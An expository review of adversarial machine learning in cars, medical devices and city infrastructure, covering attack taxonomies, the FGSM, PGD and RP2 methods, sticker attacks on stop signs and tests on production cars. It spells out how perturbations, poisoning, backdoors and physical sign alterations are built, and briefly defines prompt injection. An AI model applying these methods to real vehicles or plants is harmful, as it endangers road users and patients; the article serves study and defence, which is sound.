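# Adversarial machine learning in smart transportation, smart healthcare and smart cities

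## Adversarial machine learning and where it enters vehicles, hospitals and cities

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a machine-learning model err, by altering its inputs or the data it learns from, and of how to stop them. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could get past simple spam filters by adjusting their messages, and in 2013 two groups independently worked out how to calculate small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Similar models are now used to read road signs, medical scans and heart signals, and to detect intruders in water plants.

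A car, an insulin pump and a power grid are all cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and act on the physical world. Unlike a spam filter's mistake, an error in one of these systems can cause a movement, deliver a dose or open a valve. Not every error has a physical effect, and much of the difficulty in reading this research is telling which ones do.

### Attacks during training and attacks during use

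Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Most of the names below are theirs.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a model that is already trained and in use. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. The attacker usually keeps the perturbation small or confines it to a small area, so that a person notices nothing or notices only a sticker.

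Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data, either to make the model worse across the board (availability poisoning) or to change its answers on a few chosen cases (targeted poisoning). Availability poisoning tends to be noticeable because accuracy drops, but targeted poisoning can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss it. Industrial plants have a particular weakness because their signals drift over time, so operators often retrain anomaly detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the readings of a corrupted sensor during that period can get the detector to accept the same readings later, during the real attack.

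A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them. The trained classifier then assigned the planted label to any image with the patch and behaved normally otherwise. The attacker has to alter both the training data and a later input.

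In model extraction, an attacker queries a model, records its answers and uses them to build a copy, without changing the original's behaviour. An exact copy is generally impossible, but an approximate one is often enough, because the attacker usually wants it for preparing another attack in private. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy attack. An older survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018), uses the broader term "exploratory attacks" for any attempt to learn about a model by probing it.

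Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text in its input as an instruction. The text may come directly from the user. When it is in a document or message that the model reads, NIST calls the attack indirect prompt injection.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has access to some of these, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker has only what anyone can observe from outside the model.

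*Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) leaves white-box attacks out of its survey of attack research because few people outside a manufacturer could mount one on a car or a pump. That seems sensible for estimating present danger, but a poor way to judge a defence. A defence that fails once somebody has the model's parameters depends on keeping them secret, and extraction attacks aim to recover them. The survey does include white-box attacks when it covers defences.

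Black-box attackers have two main methods. The first is to query the model, watch how its confidence score or final label responds, and adjust the input accordingly. Recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is a small number for an online service, but those queries are hard to make through a camera in a moving car. The second method, called transfer, is to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. It often does, apparently because models that learn the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Chakraborty and colleagues also distinguish attackers who can choose their queries from those who can only record the inputs and outputs that happen to pass by. This matters for devices because attackers who can only record need far more data.

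*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that nearly every attack in the papers it reviewed needed no prior knowledge of the vehicle's system.

### How an evasion attack finds its perturbation

Write x for the input, y for the correct answer and θ for the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is low when the model answers correctly and high when it does not. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts θ to bring the loss down. The evasion attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the input to push the loss up:

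maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ in S

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates the problem using a set S of perturbations that the attacker may use. S usually contains every perturbation δ that changes no single input value by more than a limit ε (the max norm, written ℓ∞). Another common choice, the ℓ2 norm, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Neither limit fits a sticker well, so researchers restrict the area it covers instead.

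Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the quickest way to get an approximate answer, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

1. Run the input through the model and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image this gives one number per pixel, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
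3. Throw away the size of each number and keep its sign, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.

The adversarial example is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)). The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit ε applies to each pixel separately. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, changing every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss would increase it the most.

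For a deep network the loss is not a straight line, and the gradient at the starting image becomes a poor guide some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and looking again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to that limit after each step. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the loss stops rising. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Since the end point could depend on the start, the attacker also tries several random starting points within the limit.

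Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of small images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and PGD became a standard test of robustness. The conjecture is unproven and based on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of thumbnail photographs.

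### A worked example

A linear classifier for 100-by-100 grey images has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score s. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into a probability. In one example, every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and a clean photograph of a stop sign scores +1.5, which gives "stop sign" a probability of about 0.82.

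The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 changes lower it by 2. The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, the probability falls to about 0.38, and the classifier no longer identifies a stop sign.

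The small changes add up because they all push the score the same way. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. With 10,000 random signs, the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. So a model can handle camera noise well and still fail against a perturbation no larger than the noise. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, about as many as a network without such training.

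In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows in proportion to n as long as the weights do not shrink, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same attack would move the score by only 0.02 and fail.

FGSM is exact for a linear model because the gradient points the same way everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM raised the error to 99% (with a much larger ε than in the example above, though a person could still read the digits). They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason because they are close enough to linear in practice. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted, but it has held up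 less well since. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along the line from an image to its FGSM version. There were significantly more than along a line in a random direction, whereas the linear explanation would put the image and its altered version on the same piece. The arithmetic above therefore fully explains the linear case but gives only a rough intuition for deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that models rely on patterns that are useful for prediction but do not match anything in human perception.

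### From sensor to person

All of this treats x as a list of numbers that the attacker can edit. In a vehicle, a hospital or a city, the model is part of a larger system that supplies those numbers and uses the model's output.

| Stage | Examples | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Camera, heart-signal electrode, flow meter | Change the scene or the signal with a sticker, a light or a false echo |
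| Network | In-vehicle wiring, hospital image archive, link to a control room | Alter readings on their way, or replace a stored file |
| Model | Sign detector, scan classifier, intrusion detector | Poison the training data, plant a backdoor, or send queries to copy the model |
| Controller | Braking logic, dose calculation, signal timing | Feed it a false picture through the stages above |
| Actuator | Brakes, pump, valve | Forge commands, which is ordinary hacking |
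| Person | Driver, radiologist, plant operator | Rely on the person to accept a wrong output, or keep an alarm from reaching them |

An attack through the sensor needs no access to any computer, which makes it the most distinctive threat in this field and also the hardest to carry out precisely. An attack through the network gives the attacker exact control of the data the model receives, but it requires a break-in, and someone who has already broken into a hospital archive may have simpler ways to do harm. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity, so a study of altered scans, for example, assumes that those defenses have already failed.

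Sensor readings also have constraints that photographs lack. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that monitors a tank of sulphuric acid for anomalies. An attacker could hide an overflow by altering the reported flow rates, but the figures must stay within the range that the gauge can report, and related readings must change together. Network traffic is even more constrained. Changing the protocol of a malicious packet may stop its attack from working, although the number of acknowledgement packets can vary freely. A single limit ε on every input therefore poorly describes what such an attacker can do.

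Downstream, the controller has only the model's output to act on. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reproduced this condition in simulation by withholding the logged evaluation data from the safety controllers, which would not have that data on a road. A controller that is working correctly can therefore brake hard for an object that does not exist.

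### Angle, distance and light

A physical attack works through objects, light or signals in the world, so the attacker gives up exact control over the pixels. Printing slightly alters a pattern's colours, and the viewing angle, distance, lighting and camera noise alter the recorded image further. Any of these changes can make a perturbation that depends on 10,000 precise adjustments ineffective.

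Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed perturbed images from a range of distances and angles, and a trained network classified most of the pictures correctly. They suggested that a car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. They thought adversarial examples might be just a curiosity unless someone could build ones that worked under most viewing conditions.

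Someone did, in the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, moved the variation inside the optimisation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for one perturbation that works on average over a whole range of conditions T. At each step it draws random transformations t from T (a rotation, a change of brightness, some camera noise), applies them to the current example and follows the averaged gradient:

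maximise the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second, with weight λ, keeps the altered object looking like the original. The transformation includes a full 3D rendering for solid objects and the printer's colour errors for printed ones.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball altered to pass for an espresso fooled the classifier less often. It was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31, and a baseball in 10. Athalye and colleagues also report that the perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. An attacker who wants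 a pattern to work from every approach to a junction will usually have to make it more visible.

That answered Lu and colleagues for classifiers, which name one object in a picture. Cars use detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them and are harder to fool.

### A wrong output and a wrong action

An attack succeeds at the component level when it makes a model's output wrong, and at the system level when it makes the whole vehicle, device or service behave wrongly, for instance by causing a car to drive through a stop line. Component-level success does not guarantee system-level success, because the model is only one part of the system. Researchers have mostly measured component-level success. *SoK* (2022), a review of security research on driving AI, found no system-level test in about three quarters of the works it examined.

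The same review cites a finding that, for attacks on camera detection alone, a success rate of up to 98% may not be enough to affect object tracking. This is plausible because a tracker keeps an object in memory when the detector misses it for a few frames. Suppose the tracker drops an object only after 60 misses in a row, which is two seconds of video at 30 frames a second, and suppose the misses are independent (on real video they are not). An attack that succeeds on 98% of frames then has a 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, chance of succeeding on every frame in a given run of 60. At 70% per frame, the chance is practically zero.

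*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reviewed published attacks that hide physical objects, such as stop signs, from a car's detector and found that all of them reported only frame-by-frame misdetection, not how the car behaved. It then reproduced several stop-sign attacks to measure their effect on the whole driving system. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the results showed that misdetection rates above 70% could still fail to change the outcome once tracking, planning and control were running. The 2026 paper uses this finding to argue for closed-loop tests on hardware, in which the car's movement changes what the camera records next, as it does on a road.

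Component figures still have some value. A tracker that smooths over missed frames may be no help against an attack that works on nearly all of them, and *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully built examples. System-level results also depend on the scenario. Braking distances on a motorway and on a local street differ so much that studies using different roads are hard to compare. Newer end-to-end driving designs also make component and system harder to separate, because a chain of learned parts runs from the camera to the driving decision. *AD²* (2026) points out that a perturbation at the input may have disproportionate effects further down the chain.

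### Families of defence

How well a defence performs in a test depends on whether the attacker knew about it. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another used adaptive attacks to defeat 13 published defences. They name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as approaches that have held up better.

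Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the trainer chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the same loss that the attacker chooses the perturbation δ to maximise. This adds a lot of computation, because every training step includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In 2017, their best network for thumbnail photographs still classified 46% correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

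Input cleaning alters the input before the model receives it, for example by smoothing, compressing or denoising it, to try to destroy the adversarial perturbation. An attacker who knows the cleaning step can account for it when optimising the perturbation, much as Athalye and colleagues accounted for rotation and lighting.

Detection leaves the model unchanged and raises an alarm when an input looks suspicious. In theory, this is about as hard as classifying the input correctly. In a cyber-physical system, the alarm must also trigger a safe response, because a car at speed must still be controlled when the detector rejects an input.

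A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, takes the most frequent answer and calculates the limit from the results. Formal verification analyses the network mathematically, which takes so much computation that it does not scale well to large networks. The proof does not cover perturbations beyond the stated limit, and a sticker or a false object may well exceed it.

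Consistency checks compare a reading with the previous video frame, a second sensor or a law of physics, so that an attacker has to falsify more than that one reading. *Weighted Average Precision* compares the detector's results between two video frames. In the acid tank, the level must rise by the inflow minus the outflow, so falsifying the level gauge alone produces readings that contradict each other, but an attacker who falsifies the level, inflow and outflow readings together can keep them consistent. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate, has the same weakness if an attacker can reach all the sensors at once.

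Developers can defend against poisoning by removing suspicious examples before training (training data sanitisation), recording where the data came from, or inspecting the finished model for a planted trigger. To counter extraction, they can limit the number of queries or look for unusual ones, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined and well-funded attacker can get around both measures.

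## What the surveys cover and how they count

Claims such as "most attacks target a single sensor" or "few papers offer a defence" usually come from surveys, and they depend heavily on which papers a survey includes and how it classifies them.

Three surveys cover most of the material on vehicles and infrastructure. Wang and colleagues review evasion attacks on cyber-physical systems in general, including power grids, factories and medical devices. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) covers only how autonomous vehicles perceive the road. An SoK, or systematisation of knowledge, is a type of review common in computer security, and this one is not the 2022 *SoK* on driving AI mentioned earlier. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) covers much the same vehicle systems but also includes data theft and attacks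 during training.

### How each survey chose its papers

Wang and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar with combinations of keywords and read the first five pages of results for each. They focused on work from 2018 to March 2023. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they filtered the rest by topic overlap, type of attack, the attacker's knowledge and novelty. The novelty filter keeps the survey readable, but it makes the survey less likely to include replications and failed attacks, which would be the most useful for judging how reliable these methods are.

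Khan and colleagues searched security, computer-vision, robotics and networking venues, followed citations in both directions and collected 124 candidate papers. They kept 48, all peer-reviewed and dated 2019 to 2025. Starting in 2019 leaves out some influential early work, such as ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack on stop signs that Gupta and Passerone describe.

Gupta and Passerone organise their survey around five research questions rather than a counted sample. They start from 16 known points of attack on biometric recognition systems, which match fingerprints or faces, and look for the equivalent of each in a vehicle. This is a reasonable way to avoid overlooking a kind of attack, but it cannot show how often researchers have tried each one.

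| Survey | Sector | Period | Papers | Selection | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cyber-physical systems, sensor data and network traffic | Mainly 2018 to March 2023 | 36 attack papers discussed in the text (own count) | Keyword search, then filters including novelty; no white-box attacks | Attacker's knowledge, position, strategy, goal, size of perturbation, number of inputs altered |
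| Khan and colleagues | Vehicle perception | 2019 to 2025 | 48 of 124 | Peer-reviewed papers on perception attacks | Seven dimensions, including sensor, stage and goal; 20 attack methods |
| Gupta and Passerone | Vehicle vision | No fixed period | No counted sample | Five research questions | Three attack surfaces (data, model, input); eight attack types |

### Where the papers cluster

Khan and colleagues list 17 papers on attacks against cameras, 17 on LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), 7 on radar and 7 on sensor fusion. They also sort the papers by the stage attacked, and count 41 on altering raw sensor input, 7 on interfering with processing and 6 on targeting the fusion step. The first set of counts adds up to 48 and the second to 54, so some papers must appear more than once. The 41 for raw input and the 7 for sensor fusion come from different columns, so they are not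 parts of one total, even though they also add up to 48.

Only three of the seven papers in the fusion group study an attacker who targets several sensors at once to corrupt object detection. A fourth also targets several sensors, but it concerns the car's estimate of its own position. The other three disturb a single sensor and measure how far the error gets through the fusion, and one of these concerns position rather than object detection.

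Khan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the complexity of the experiments. Attacking several sensors together requires precise timing, as well as expensive hardware, advanced simulators or access to commercial vehicles whose fusion software few academics can see. Gupta and Passerone's ratings of attacker capability partly support that explanation. They rate camera attacks as low, since a printed patch may be enough, LiDAR attacks as medium and radar attacks as medium to high. Radar is the least studied of the three sensors, but LiDAR has as many papers as cameras, so difficulty cannot be the only explanation.

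The sensors attacked in the papers also match those on actual cars rather poorly. According to Gupta and Passerone, Tesla's current system has 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR, while Waymo's has 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars. About a third of the papers Khan and colleagues cover therefore attack LiDAR, which a Tesla does not carry. Waymo combines several types of sensor, so an attack on one alone does not establish what the whole system would do.

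About half of the 48 papers use KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driven around Karlsruhe in Germany, or a version of it with added labels. Results that agree across these papers may agree partly because the roads, sensors and weather are the same.

Wang and colleagues' survey, by contrast, concentrates on attacks against detectors of malicious network traffic, the subject of 22 of the 36 attack papers it discusses. Seven others concern electric power, two concern industrial processes, two concern medical devices, and three concern time-series models in general, including one that forecasts both Google's share price and household electricity use. None covers attacks on a car's perception, a traffic signal or a public camera, although the survey's search terms included "automotive" and "surveillance".

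Wang and colleagues defend including ordinary network traffic by arguing that attacks look similar across protocols and that few datasets record specialised industrial networks. That may be fair for a flood of packets meant to overwhelm a server, but it is less convincing for a command that opens a valve, because the physical process limits what an attacker can plausibly send. They also criticise one of the datasets, KDD99, as badly outdated. The survey's high success rates therefore mostly describe attacks on network monitoring, some of them tested on old data, and can't be assumed to hold for pumps, grids or vehicles.

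### Figures that do not agree

Khan and colleagues write that about 75% of the 48 papers they survey offer no defence or only a narrow one, and that 16 introduce defences designed for multi-sensor or fusion-level threats. These figures are inconsistent, since the remaining 32 papers make up 67% of the total.

The figure of 16 matches a column that records whether a paper proposes fusion as a defence, and 14 of those 16 papers are about attacking a single sensor. They show that a camera, LiDAR or radar can be fooled and then recommend combining it with other sensors. Khan and colleagues themselves complain that such papers give no evidence that the recommended fusion would stop the attack, so calling them defences designed for fusion-level threats is too generous. A third of all the papers surveyed recommend fusion, but fewer must have tested it against the attack in question.

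Their count of physical tests has a similar problem. The text says that only 15 papers include real-world testing, but the accompanying list gives real-world conditions, such as night or sunshine, for more than 15. It marks roughly 15 as "not found", so 15 may be the number of papers without real-world testing. The figure of 15 out of 48 is therefore not reliable enough to repeat, though either way few papers test across a wide range of weather.

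### What happens when white-box attacks are left out

Wang and colleagues exclude white-box attacks, but they define "black-box" loosely. Their black-box attacker may hold some or all of the model's training data without knowing the model itself, because they assume the attacker has already broken into the network and listened for a long time. Under the NIST definitions used earlier, that attacker would be grey-box.

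Many of the surveyed attackers still use the excluded white-box methods, such as FGSM or PGD, on a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Wang and colleagues report that such transferred attacks outnumber genuine black-box ones. Reported success rates for transfer run from about 73% to 100%, but Wang and colleagues caution that the attacker must have all or nearly all of the training data. In one power-grid study, the substitute even had the same training settings as the target, which Wang and colleagues call too ideal for the real world.

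The exclusion therefore hides the worst case, in which the attacker has the model itself. It also makes "black-box" attacks look more dangerous than they would be for a true outsider, because many of the attackers under that label have data that an outsider would struggle to get. When a paper tried several sizes of perturbation, Wang and colleagues used a size at which the attack was highly effective, so their tables show what an attack can do under favourable settings. An average over all settings would be lower.

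A fully informed attacker is also more plausible than the exclusion implies. Wang and colleagues themselves count people who know a model's architecture, parameters and training data as insiders. To show how much damage a knowledgeable insider can do, they cite the sewage spill in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a former employee used a stolen radio unit to send commands to 46 pumping stations. The attack involved no machine learning, but an employee who knows the equipment that well might also know the model that monitors it.

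Wang and colleagues' rule would distort a survey of vehicles in another way. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tend to assume white-box knowledge. Applying the rule to those 48 papers would remove a disproportionate share of the LiDAR and radar work. A reader might then conclude that these sensors are safer, when the papers were removed only because they assumed white-box knowledge.

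In contrast, the 2024 taxonomy of system-level attacks on vehicles reported that almost no attacks needed prior knowledge of the vehicle's system. The two reviews probably define knowledge differently. An attacker may need the parameters of a LiDAR detector to design an object that it will miss, but know nothing about the rest of the car. Percentages of "black-box attacks" from different surveys should not be compared until it is clear which parts of the system the attacker is assumed not to know.

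Wang and colleagues concentrate on attacks that produce a wrong answer and give little space to attacks that make a model unusable. Khan and colleagues include the latter as denial of service. For example, an attacker can give an object tracker so many false bounding boxes that it falls behind, and in a car that delay can be as bad as a wrong answer.

### The same attack under different names

The surveys' categories differ too much for their totals to be added meaningfully. One example is the frustum attack, which places false LiDAR points where they agree with the camera image. Khan and colleagues count it as an attack on fusion, but Gupta and Passerone, whose scheme has no separate category for fusion, discuss it as evasion through the input.

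Gupta and Passerone list backdoors under both data poisoning and "logic corruption", their name for deliberate changes to a model's parameters or structure. Both descriptions are accurate, since the attacker poisons the data and the model changes as a result, but anyone adding up attacks by category would count the same attack twice.

Their list of eight attack types can also make the types look equally well studied. It includes evasion, data theft, model extraction, side-channel attacks (which infer a model's details from signs such as power use or timing) and others, but nearly all the experiments in their review of detection and sign recognition involve evasion. The list is useful for comparing the access each attack needs. Evasion may need only a line of sight to the car, while poisoning generally needs privileged access to the data pipeline. Extraction needs repeated queries, which an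 attacker may be able to send remotely, and an extracted model can help in attacking every vehicle that uses the same model.

Defences are also hard to compare across the surveys. Wang and colleagues sort them by whether the defender changes the training data, the training process or the model, or adds a separate detector that screens inputs. Khan and colleagues mainly record whether a paper recommends fusion. Their comparison has no separate column for adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues found to be the most widely adopted defence in their survey.

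### Clinics and cities

The healthcare surveys divide the subject differently. Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*, follow a medical model from data collection to deployment and cover privacy as well as adversarial attacks. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, cover only medical images and group the work by application. They also benchmarked adversarially trained diagnostic models themselves, which is more useful than collecting published accuracy figures because figures from papers with different perturbation limits are not directly comparable.

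"Smart city" is the vaguest of the three labels. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2022) discusses security together with data management and ethics, so it is a poor guide to how many attacks anyone has tried on city systems. Wang and colleagues' survey is a better guide because they searched for smart grids, healthcare, vehicles and surveillance together. Of the 36 attack papers, the seven on electric power most clearly concern a city service. They use simulated grids, testbed data and meter readings, and none reports an attack on a working city grid.

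Besides Maroochy Shire, Wang and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, the WannaCry ransomware and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. These incidents show that attackers can get into cyber-physical systems and stay there, but they were conventional intrusions that did not depend on fooling a machine-learning model. Wang and colleagues say that real evasion attacks on such systems are still rare, partly because the systems do not yet use machine learning widely. The surveys' results on smart cities therefore come mostly from network monitoring, power models and other separate sectors, with little direct evidence about a city's own signals, cameras or control rooms.

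## Altered road signs

Researchers have tested altered road signs on stand-alone classifiers, in simulated driving and on commercially available cars. Reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because "success" meant a misread photograph in one experiment and a missing dashboard symbol in another.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) set out to design stickers that would make a classifier label a real stop sign as a speed limit sign from almost anywhere on the approach. They had full access to the classifier. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), averages over many views of the sign, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over transformations, but many of the views are real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, because simulated views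 can miss physical effects.

RP2 looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

Here xᵢ is one view of the sign, and J is low when the classifier f gives the wrong answer y* that the attacker wants. Tᵢ turns and stretches the pattern to match the sign in that view. The mask M equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern stays off the background, which an attacker can't control. The first term keeps the change small, and N penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. To decide where the stickers should go, the team ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places, then shaped the mask around those places to look like graffiti.

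The researchers attacked two classifiers of their own, one trained on US signs (91% accurate) and one trained mostly on German signs (95.7%). For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. An abstract pattern of black and white stickers made the first classifier label the sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, and a similar pattern made the second label it as "speed limit 80" in 12. Stickers shaped like graffiti words worked in 10 of the 15, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer.

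The drive-by tests used a phone mounted on a car that approached the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph. The classifiers labeled every tenth frame of the video. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second. A printed poster of a stop sign with subtler changes succeeded in every frame against the first classifier.

The car only carried the phone, and the team cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With random crops that kept most of the sign, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer 70% and 60% of the time, but still gave a wrong answer of any kind 90% and 100% of the time.

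The team had also tried the stickers only on classifiers, not on the detectors that cars use. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits them with showing that the best detectors of the time resisted the stickers. Eykholt's group then adapted RP2 to detectors, and later researchers tried that version on production cars.

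### Printed signs on a test track

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers had no access to the model inside the car, so they designed signs to fool their own classifier and relied on the same signs fooling the car's. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could read no others.

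The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, so they screened them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed the screen from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to design the signs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views, and the researchers chose which ones to print from these. They kept the changes to shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage on a black and white sign.

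The team then drove the car round a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded its readings from the internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car and, most impressively, those signs did so on almost every lap. The 40% figure covers only signs that had already passed a strict selection, tested on one car, so it isn't the chance that an altered sign will work.

The results also depend on how the team counted successes. Some signs froze the recognition system for about a minute, which the team counted as a success. When the car displayed nothing, the team counted a failure, reasoning that ignoring an altered sign is a valid response. That reasoning is hard to accept when there is a genuine speed limit under the alteration, and later work on hiding signs counts the same outcome as a success for the attacker.

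### Four production cars

Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. (The survey of cyber-physical systems is by a different Wang team.) They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but do not say which four they used. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack.

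They tested hiding attacks, which are meant to stop a car from registering a real sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, a 2019 attack called SIB and a 2022 attack called FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three and designed each against two substitute detectors. The team put the signs on the roof of a car park and drove past three times for each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitutes and five functions.

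All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered signs did not fool the car on any of the three runs. In the other two, which both tested the stop-sign function of the same car, they succeeded on all three runs. Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

The 6.67% comes entirely from one car, which missed two particular altered signs in all three runs, so it doesn't mean that every car misses one altered sign in 15. An attacker who knows which car to target would care about that car's repeated failures, but a regulator estimating the danger to traffic in general would care more that nothing else worked on any car. Three runs are also too few to show that the two signs would always fool the car, since an attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed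 three times in a row one time in eight.

The published transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would succeed. The two successes came from RP2 and SIB, which had reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. FTE had a reported rate of 89.8% and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars in this test. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why one stop-sign function was so weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that carmakers are slow to adopt newer models.

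They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure includes every car sold by all five candidate brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

### What a car remembers

Trackers typically drop an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign for much longer. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and cleared it only after passing its position, a behaviour the team calls spatial memorisation.

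Because the car stores a sign after detecting it even once, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must fool the car throughout its approach, while one who wants the car to register a false sign needs to succeed only once.

Suppose the camera records 20 independent frames on the approach, and the car stores a sign after a single detection. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames has to succeed in all 20, and the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A poster that the car mistakes for a sign in only 10% of frames has to succeed just once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The poster is therefore more likely to succeed over the whole approach, even though the hiding attack's success rate per frame is more than nine times as high.

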